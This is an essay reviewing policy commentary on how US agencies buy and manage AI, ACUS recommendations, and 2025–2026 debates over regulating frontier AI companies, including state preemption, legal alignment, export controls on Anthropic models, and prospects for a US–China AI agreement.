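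Kroll's main example was résumé-sorting software that ranks women lower because the employer has promoted fewer women. A contract could require a test for bias, and the vendor could then adjust the rankings, but the employer would still be failing to promote women. Casovan and Shankar also discussed hiring software, but they mainly wanted buyers to check it against laws such as New York City's requirement for a bias audit. They acknowledged that the city's law did not specify which kinds of discrimination to test for.

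Under Kroll's approach, the school district would pay people to monitor the scores after the purchase and would train principals to know when to overrule them. If teachers in poor schools kept scoring badly, the district would look into conditions at those schools before asking the vendor to correct the formula.

The two sides are closer than Kroll's title suggests. Kroll accepted that organizations can buy AI responsibly, while Casovan and Shankar wanted testing to continue during use, and Rubenstein covered problems that arise after the contract is signed. They disagree mainly about how much a buyer should trust a system because it has met every requirement. Kroll thought requirements alone create an "illusion of control".

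He is right that a contract is not enough. Salem recounted in the 2026 essay on arbitrariness that Arkansas hired a company in 2016 to automate its assessments of disabled patients, and that the algorithm cut an amputee's home care because the patient had no "foot problems". Someone who understood the patients had to catch that mistake. But managers also need information that only a contract can secure. The Texas district could have hired a large monitoring staff and still been unable to see how the company calculated its scores. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, has since reported both kinds of problem in federal AI purchases, finding that agencies struggle to obtain data rights and that models can get worse after delivery.

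Contract terms also don't cover AI that agencies get without negotiating a contract. *Government by Algorithm*, the 2020 survey that Cuéllar co-wrote, found that agencies' own staff had built 53 percent of the AI in use, according to *To Ensure More Trustworthy AI, Use an Old Government Tool*, in Issues in Science and Technology. Tech Policy Press reported in *Want Accountable AI in Government?* that city employees buy cheap tools with government purchasing cards, use free ones like ChatGPT, or find that a vendor has added AI to software they already had. Kroll's approach works better in these cases because a management program can cover every system in use, however the agency got it.

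Both approaches depend on someone being willing to refuse. According to a review in Jotwell, the law professor Albert Sanchez-Graells has argued that a purchasing office is badly placed to check the department that wants the AI, because it works for that department. A monitoring team that reports to the officials who chose the system has the same problem.

### The recurring Series on ACUS recommendations

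The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) is a federal agency that studies how other agencies work and recommends improvements, which it cannot enforce. After ACUS adopts recommendations, The Regulatory Review often runs a series about them. *Improving Participation, Impact, and Fairness in the Administrative State* (2021) included advice on computer-generated comments about proposed rules, and *Using Technology and Contractors in the Administrative State* (2022) covered automated tools that give the public legal guidance. The editors write in their introductions that they invited contributions from ACUS staff and outside experts who had helped develop the recommendations. These contributors know the reasons behind the wording but are unlikely to criticize the recommendations as too weak.

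Mark Thomson, a deputy research director at ACUS, and John Cooney, a senior fellow there, wrote about the broadest of these documents in *Using Artificial Intelligence in Administrative Agencies*, on May 26, 2021. Cooney had also chaired the committee that drafted the document. ACUS mentioned this when it reposted the essay, but his biography in The Regulatory Review omitted it. The committee drew on two reports commissioned by ACUS, one by Cuéllar and three other law professors and one by Coglianese, so both sides of the earlier debate over automated government contributed to the document.

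The result, *Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), covers nine topics, including transparency, bias, privacy, security and obtaining AI systems. Thomson and Cooney explained that the committee had deliberately avoided saying which tools to use or when an agency has handed over too much authority. They expected specific advice to go out of date quickly, and they considered the tradeoffs a policy matter for each agency. The lack of specifics makes the document durable but also hard to violate. ACUS was much firmer on contracts, telling agencies not to commit to proprietary AI unless they were confident that people inside and outside the agency would have adequate access to information about it. An agency that followed this advice could hardly have accepted the secrecy that the Texas school district did.

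*Using Technology to Improve Administration* (September 2023) presented four ACUS recommendations. One was on using AI for retrospective review, in which agencies revisit old rules and fix or remove them. Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, proposed the study to ACUS and wrote the report behind that recommendation. She and Cade Mallett, then a student there, described the findings in *Artificial Intelligence for Retrospective Regulatory Review* (2023).

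The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) used a contractor's tool to correct nearly 100 citations and many typing errors in its rules, and the public learned of the tool only when the department issued the final changes. The Defense Department's GAMECHANGER, which searches the department's huge stock of policies, cut some queries "from months to seconds", according to an official there, and saved almost $11 million a year. In a test, software from two Dutch organizations found contradictions in Medicare and Medicaid rules on portable oxygen, but officials already knew about them, so the test did not show whether the software could find new ones.

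Sharkey and Mallett insisted that such tools be open source, so that agencies could share them and avoid depending on one vendor. Sharkey also interviewed officials at eight other agencies. These agencies still did most of this work manually, though all but one were open to using AI.

The work soon went far beyond fixing citations. By the summer of 2025, DOGE had used a tool called SweetREX to review more than a thousand sections of housing regulations and, reportedly, to write all of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's deregulations, according to *FAR from the APA*, on Notice & Comment. At a July 2026 panel that included Coglianese, experts warned that using AI to cut rules could expose agencies to greater legal risk, according to Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026).

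Kazia Nowacki, another deputy research director at ACUS, wrote *The Perils and Promise of AI in Regulatory Enforcement*, published on June 3, 2025. It explains ACUS's Recommendation 2024-5, which covers algorithms that help agencies detect and prosecute violations. The Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, uses machine learning to spot suspicious filings and insider trading, according to a 2024 report that ACUS commissioned from Karanicolas for the recommendation. Karanicolas went on to criticize the Trump administration's automation drive in spring 2025. ACUS advised agencies to set up oversight, control the quality of their data, disclose how they use the tools, and give affected people a way to get mistakes corrected. Nowacki presented this advice as compatible with the new administration's push for AI but offered no evidence on whether agencies were following the recommendation.

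### Management-based regulation inside government

Much of this advice asks agencies to manage their own risks. Scholars call it management-based regulation when a regulator requires an organization to do this, instead of prescribing a technology or a result. Coglianese argued for applying it to AI in *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (January 2024). He wrote that AI systems differ too much, and change too fast, for a regulator to dictate their design. Rules that require a particular result don't work well either, because nobody has defined "fair" or "explainable" precisely enough to measure. But regulators can make organizations plan for risks, monitor them, train staff and keep records, as they already do for food safety and chemical plants.

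Coglianese acknowledged that the long-term evidence is less clear and that such duties can become routine paperwork unless regulators keep checking. He and the computer scientist Colton Crum developed the idea in *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), whose title contrasts flexible control with fixed barriers.

He saw the same approach in President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which gave dozens of agencies tasks on AI safety, privacy and fairness. *Biden's Artificial Intelligence Legacy*, a Saturday Seminar from June 15, 2024, includes his phrase for the approach, "people and processes", and summarizes six works on the order and the future of AI regulation. Two of them raise problems for the approach. The GAO had found that agencies' lists of their own AI systems were incomplete and inaccurate, and an agency can't manage a system it hasn't listed. Law professor Hannah Bloch-Wehba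 worried about the power of private companies whose algorithms government relies on, and looked to civilian oversight, including alliances of labor and social movements. The other works range from Jennifer Huddleston's case for a "light touch" to Steven Arango's proposal to restrict access to powerful general-purpose models.

The order lasted seven more months, until Donald Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. On April 3, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies for the president, replaced Biden's memos on using and buying AI with M-25-21 and M-25-22. The new memos favor American AI but still require risk assessments for systems that could significantly affect people, according to Lotus Bell's *Current OMB Requirements for Federal AI Use and Procurement*. Under the buying memo, vendors need explicit consent to train commercial models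 on an agency's nonpublic data, according to *OMB Issues Memoranda on Use and Acquisition of AI by Federal Agencies* by the law firm PilieroMazza. Agencies had 180 days to comply, and IAPP's *How the U.S. DOJ has revamped its AI procurement process* reports that the rules would govern all contracts after that. In July 2025, the White House added an action plan and three executive orders that pressed agencies to buy and deploy AI quickly, as Lee, Huffman and colleagues described in *The White House Sets Forth Vision For AI Procurement And Deployment* (2025).

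Trump ended Biden's order but kept much of its management-based approach. In *AI Governance Starts at Home*, published on February 24, 2026, technology manager Kostakis Bouzoukas examined how the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) was applying that approach. HHS had released a 20-page AI strategy in December 2025, promising a governance board, a list of AI uses across the department, and testing, independent review and monitoring for high-impact systems. Bouzoukas called this a live test of management-based regulation and thought other departments could learn from it.

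He also saw two weaknesses. HHS promised plain-language summaries of its high-impact systems but did not fully explain whether these would reveal the design choices that Jacobs and Mulligan had written about, especially in tools from outside companies. HHS also proposed measuring success partly by the share of high-impact systems that had completed a review, which could reward fast reviews over careful ones. It expected its AI projects to grow by about 70 percent in a single year.

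The comparison with management-based regulation is imperfect, because in food safety a separate regulator inspects the company's plan. HHS answers to OMB, but its own leaders run the reviews, and they also want AI to speed up drug approvals, claims decisions and grant reviews. Bouzoukas therefore asked how many high-impact systems HHS had reviewed and how often it had suspended a project because the reviewers were not satisfied. The department has promised to shut down high-impact systems that do not comply, according to MeriTalk's *HHS Rolls Out Department-Wide AI Strategy*. A public count of suspensions and shutdowns, with the reasons for each, would therefore be better evidence than the share of reviews completed.

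## Essays of 2025 and 2026 on regulating AI companies

In 2025 and 2026, contributors to The Regulatory Review disagreed about how to regulate the private companies that build the most capable AI models. They disagreed about which dangers deserve new rules, whether the federal government or the states should write them, and how to control AI that crosses borders. Most contributors on domestic regulation were legal academics or former officials now in business, and none worked for an advocacy group. The publication's staff contributed an interview. Only one of the domestic pieces is mainly about catastrophic risk, meaning harm on the scale of an engineered pandemic.

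### What regulation should target

Kevin Frazier, the AI innovation and law fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, published *Focusing AI Governance on Qualitative Capability Leaps* on May 6, 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek had recently built an advanced model for less than leading American labs spent, and released it for others to download. Vice President JD Vance had made clear in Paris that the Trump administration was losing interest in international agreements on AI safety. Frazier accepted that the administration now wanted to talk about AI security instead, and asked what AI security should cover.

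He proposed a test he called "threshold breach", in which regulators would ask whether AI lets people do something that used to be impossible or that only a few well-funded groups could do. If it does, the danger needs new rules. If AI only makes an old problem worse, existing law can handle it with modest changes.

Frazier's most urgent example was biological weapons. Governments can monitor, to some extent, whether another state is buying suspicious chemicals or equipment, but not everyone who might use AI to design a pathogen. He also worried about software that finds and attacks weaknesses in critical infrastructure without human direction, and about small armed groups with autonomous weapons. He wanted Congress to require supervised access to biological design tools, security tests for autonomous systems, and limits built into the hardware that runs the riskiest models. He also wanted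 it to pay for faster vaccine development and for essential facilities to have backup controls that are not connected to any network.

Most other software, such as tutoring programs and tools for scheduling medical appointments, would count as "boring AI". Frazier's best argument for leaving it alone is that broad rules could protect the biggest companies from competition. Large technology companies can afford compliance departments, but a small firm making software for patients with a rare disease may not be able to.

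The test is hard to apply. Frazier used privacy as a borderline case. A model can infer a pregnancy from shopping records, and people cannot meaningfully consent to the collection of a fact that does not exist until the model infers it. He thought this was a new capability but allowed that others might disagree. Deepfakes are harder to classify. Frazier treated them as an extension of older misinformation, but AI has given ordinary people a skill that few had before, which is part of his definition. Deepfakes differ from pathogens mainly in how many people they could kill, so severity may matter more to his test than novelty.

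Two months later, Frazier was more concerned that the public heard too much about danger. In *It's Time for Humanity's Best Exam for AI* (July 19, 2025), he criticized the benchmarks, or standard tests, that companies and journalists use to compare models. Many measure raw ability or the potential for misuse, and one of the best known has the ominous name Humanity's Last Exam. Because AI labs compete fiercely for high scores, Frazier proposed a benchmark for social benefit to direct that competition toward useful work. An independent consortium would choose the tasks, which might include detecting a diabetic eye disease with over 95 percent accuracy or giving six hours' warning of local floods.

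Some of Frazier's tasks are more like prize challenges than tests. One is to produce three new antibiotics within a year, and another is to write lesson plans that raise students' results by two grade levels. Researchers would need months of laboratory or classroom work to score either, and AI companies would probably have released newer models by then. His July complaint about alarming headlines is also in some tension with his May essay, because Congress can restrict a dangerous capability only if someone tests for it, and those tests produce such headlines. He did say that assessing risks is important, so he objects to the balance of testing, not to safety tests themselves.

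In *Regulatory Policy and Practice on AI's Frontier* (July 7, 2025), John Nay and Troy Paredes asked whether existing regulations still work when companies use AI. They argued that agencies should keep their goals, such as protecting investors, but change requirements that no longer suit the technology. To do this well, agencies would have to hire many more computer scientists and engineers. Nay is the founder and chief executive of Norm Ai, which makes AI software for legal and compliance work. Paredes advises the company and was a member of the Securities and Exchange Commission from 2008 to 2013.

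Nay and Paredes described how the new staff might work with an agency's lawyers. The lawyers would write questions to check how a language model interprets a legal duty, and the engineers would run them many times and measure how often the model gets the law right. The agency could use the results to decide where a rule should allow for AI and where a person still has to make the decision. The two also suggested that agencies use AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, for a first review of permit and license applications.

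Nay and Paredes's argument exposes a gap in Frazier's. He would leave ordinary AI to existing law, but they pointed out that officials wrote much of that law before anyone expected software to act by itself. However, they did not name any rule that needs changing, so it is hard to tell how serious the problem is. They also have a commercial interest in regulators becoming comfortable with AI. Their essay mentions misuse and disruption but does not discuss catastrophe.

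### Teaching AI systems to follow the law

Jack Boeglin, a fellow at the University of Pennsylvania's law school, would use law to shape the conduct of the AI system itself. He clerked for Justices Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Sonia Sotomayor and later practised technology law. In *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Alignment*, an interview published on May 17, 2026, he discussed the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting AI systems to understand what people want and to carry it out in keeping with human values. Under his approach, which he calls legal alignment, developers would teach their systems to follow the rules and norms that already apply to ordinary people.

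Legal alignment differs from most AI regulation, including the European Union's, which governs how companies develop their products. Such regulation might require a company to test a model before releasing it, while legal alignment concerns what the model does after release. Suppose a landlord tells an AI agent to get a tenant out by Friday. A human property manager would know that the law forbids changing the locks or cutting off the heat, and that a tenant is entitled to proper notice. A legally aligned agent would follow the same rules and tell the landlord that Friday was not possible.

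Law can also help a system interpret its instructions. For centuries, courts have heard disputes in which one person was unhappy with how another carried out a request. They have had to decide what the instruction meant, what it left to the other person's judgment, and which methods it did not authorize. Boeglin thinks AI developers face a new version of this problem. In his law review article developing the idea, *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law* (2026), he writes that earlier commentators had treated law as a constraint imposed from above, like an umpire who calls fouls.

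Boeglin's strongest argument is about legitimacy. At present, he said, alignment mostly reflects the personal views of people who work at leading AI companies. The public has at least some say in making laws, although he admitted that the process often leaves people out. In his 2016 series, Cuéllar raised a similar concern about who sets a program's goals. He and Boeglin co-wrote *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) with Noam Kolt, Nicholas Caputo and many others.

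Legal alignment would also let a system behave differently in different countries, which Boeglin considers an advantage. But some countries have laws that a developer would not want its system to enforce. Boeglin says the developer could reasonably refuse to align its system with those laws, just as some technology companies refuse to offer products in certain countries. Allowing this weakens the argument from legitimacy, because company employees would again be deciding whose values count. The law also permits much harmful behavior, so a system that only obeyed the law could still lie to its user in ways no court would punish.

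Boeglin said the risks of misalignment could be "monumental" if AI becomes part of every government and workplace. His only concrete example, the recent lawsuits against AI companies, was much smaller in scale. Some of those lawsuits concern chatbots' alleged role in teenagers' suicides.

### Who should regulate in the United States

In the summer of 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a large tax bill. Richard Pierce, a law professor at George Washington University, responded on July 3 with *One In, Fifty Out*. The title refers to President Trump's order that agencies eliminate ten rules for every new one they issue. Pierce suggested that Trump could beat that ratio with a single federal regulation on AI, which could preempt, or displace, as many as fifty state ones.

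Pierce's main point was that the federal government "cannot preempt state action by doing nothing," not that the president can simply cancel state laws. If the federal government declines to regulate AI, the states will, and companies will face a confusing mixture of requirements. An agency can override inconsistent state rules only by issuing its own, which means drafting a proposal, then reading and answering a large number of public comments. Pierce saw two obstacles. The administration had just removed many of the employees who do this work, and he could not identify an agency with the authority to write comprehensive rules for AI. The staff cuts are also a problem for Nay and Paredes, who wanted agencies to recruit more experts.

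Pierce proposed a statute instead, and cited the Toxic Substances Control Act, the main federal law on industrial chemicals, which a bipartisan majority in Congress amended in 2016. Manufacturers accepted stricter federal regulation because it freed them from conflicting state rules, and supporters of regulation accepted preemption in exchange for stronger federal protection. He thought the same bargain was possible for AI and self-driving cars. He wrote that both carried serious risks, but his argument would apply equally well to risks that are not catastrophic.

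Frazier wanted to limit the states sooner. In *How Congress Can Rescue AI Innovation from a 50-State Maze*, published on December 11, 2025, he recommended regulatory sandboxes, in which a company can offer a new product with few or none of the usual legal restrictions. In return, the company usually accepts closer supervision, shares information with the regulator and keeps certain protections for consumers. The regulator can then write rules based on what actually went wrong.

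Utah and Texas had taken this approach, but Frazier argued that a sandbox in one state is of little use if another state forbids what the company wants to try. He proposed that Congress either create a safe harbor, so that other states could not penalize a lab for taking part in an approved sandbox, or temporarily suspend certain state laws. Neither option would rule out regulation later.

One of Frazier's reasons was the cost of training. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, had told a congressional hearing that a lab could not comply with even two different training standards, because it cannot afford to train a frontier model twice. Frazier also observed that technology companies often follow the strictest state's rules everywhere. This partly undercuts the first point, because a company that can follow the strictest rules everywhere needs to train its model only once. Compliance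 is impossible only where two states' demands conflict. Frazier's better complaint is that legislators in California or New York can end up setting policy for people in Texas who never voted for them.

He wrote that California and New York had acted "out of fear of speculative risks". In May he had called AI-assisted bioweapons an urgent threat and asked Congress for mandatory controls. These views are consistent if one trusts Congress, but not the states, to handle such threats. But sandboxes are a poor way to handle them, because trial and error works only when people can recover from the errors.

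Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on the evening Frazier's essay appeared. He said that coordinating policy among fifty states would put the country at a disadvantage against China, as Jacob Fischler reported in *Trump signs order to block states from regulating AI*. A month later, on January 12, 2026, David Beier responded in *A New State and Federal Compact for Artificial Intelligence*. Beier is a managing director of the firm Bay Area Capital and was Vice President Al Gore's chief domestic policy adviser. He argued that a president who nullified state laws alone would be acting illegally, because courts presume Congress does not intend to displace state law unless it clearly says so, and Congress had passed no such law on AI. This is a strong objection to preemption by decree, but a weaker one to an order that sends the Justice Department to challenge state laws in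 court, as Frazier had expected, because a judge would then decide each case.

Beier proposed that the federal government take the lead on national security, cybersecurity, and biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. States would keep control of AI data centers, because their utility commissions have decades of experience with electricity and water. They would also keep tort law, which lets people sue over fraud, negligence and other wrongs. Beier noted that these lawsuits provide a remedy for harm without imposing conflicting technical standards, so Frazier's point about training costs does not apply to them.

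Beier praised California's Senate Bill 53, a safety law for large AI systems, as a good start, and preferred it to voluntary standards because it is legally binding. But he regarded such state laws as temporary and would let Congress replace them with a similar federal law. Both he and Frazier would let Congress set the rules for training the largest models. Until it does, Beier would leave state safety laws in force, while Frazier would shield companies from some of them. Beier took weapons risks seriously enough to assign them to the federal government, but he complained that "projections of doom" had distorted the debate.

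Congress has since moved somewhat closer to Beier's division. On March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress in a four-page framework to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". A commentary in Just Security, an online forum on law and policy, called the framework thin on details. On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*, the draft would bar states for three years from specifically regulating how companies develop AI models. States could still regulate how people sell and use AI, and the draft would preserve general state laws and common-law remedies.

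The compromise soon met opposition. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) reported on June 22 that the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy had said the draft could not be the basis for productive dialogue. Anthropic, a leading AI developer, wanted courts to interpret any preemption narrowly and resolve doubts in favor of the states. Negotiations were continuing in early August, when a policy manager at the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for AI safety laws, wrote in Fortune (2026) that Congress needed to act. By then the moratorium had failed and its proposed successor was only a draft, so the bargain Pierce had recommended a year earlier had still not been reached.

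### Control across borders

While Congress debated, the Commerce Department used export law to control two AI models. On June 12, 2026, it sent Anthropic a secret letter ordering the company to deny access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to foreign nationals anywhere in the world. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Anthropic responded by withdrawing both models from everyone. Bloomberg published the letter four days later.

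*When a Chatbot Becomes an Export*, which The Regulatory Review had published by mid-October 2026, argues that the government should apply export controls to AI models through public rulemaking, not undisclosed directives. The directives at issue are most likely private letters, which skip the proposal and public comments that rulemaking involves. Each letter binds only the company that receives it.

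The legal question is whether using a model counts as exporting it. Anyone who receives a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, has a copy of the model. Someone abroad who types a question into a chatbot gets only the answer, and the weights stay on the company's computers. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule was the first to restrict exports of weights, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The Commerce Department announced in a May 2025 press release that it would not enforce that rule, according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). The letter to Anthropic went further by covering use of a model, and Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this application of export law unprecedented. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada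 sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026).

The best reason for a private letter is that the department may have to act on a dangerous weakness in a model before it can finish a rule, and describing the weakness in public could help attackers. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, defended the government's procedure on narrower grounds. He said that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

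But secrecy made the order hard to evaluate. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and some observers suspected that the government was singling the company out. In Just Security, Brian Egan wrote that the department could end this speculation, without publishing technical details, by explaining the threat, what a company must do to remove it, and whether other models might have the same problem. He also thought the department might have few options besides private orders unless the government would consider broader safety rules. Officials may therefore have turned to export law partly because there was no agreement on domestic regulation.

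The department lifted the order's controls soon afterward, on June 30, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). By then companies had reason to cooperate with a framework Trump had set up on June 2 that lets developers give the government access to advanced models before release. The framework is officially voluntary, but HSF Kramer doubted that it was voluntary in practice, since the government could threaten export controls against a company that declined.

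A later rule shows that publication alone would not settle the complaint. On November 19, 2026, the department published a rule restricting remote access to advanced chips, including by data centers that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule took effect the same day, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Unlike Anthropic's customers in June, companies could read what they had to do, but they had no chance to comment on the final wording before it bound them.

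*Transparency From AI Labs Is Key to a U.S.–China AI Agreement*, also online by mid-October, argues that AI labs should adopt the transparency rules a future agreement would require without waiting for the two governments to sign one. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, the two countries agreed during Trump's visit to China on May 13–15, 2026, to begin a government dialogue on AI, which was expected to end a two-year freeze in direct talks on AI safety. By September, fear of catastrophic risks to humanity had put AI at the top of the agenda for the leaders' next meeting, the Atlantic Council reported in *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Catastrophic risk is thus much more central to this dispute than to the one over state laws.

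The most serious objection to an AI treaty is that neither side could check whether the other was complying. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* compares such a treaty with the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the tonnage of warships. Inspectors can measure a ship, but the number of parameters in a model is a poor measure of what it can do, and outsiders can't distinguish a research program that breaks the agreement from one that follows it. The country that kept its word would fall behind. R Street therefore recommends that the United States talk to China but not sign any agreement.

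Early disclosure by the labs would solve part of this problem. If companies already published their safety tests and reported serious incidents, negotiators would know which disclosures are practical and what they reveal, and an agreement could build on those practices. But a lab that wanted to cheat could still hide a project and publish reports on its other models. American labs that disclosed more than their Chinese rivals would also face the disadvantage R Street describes, so the approach depends on labs in both countries adopting the rules at roughly the same time.
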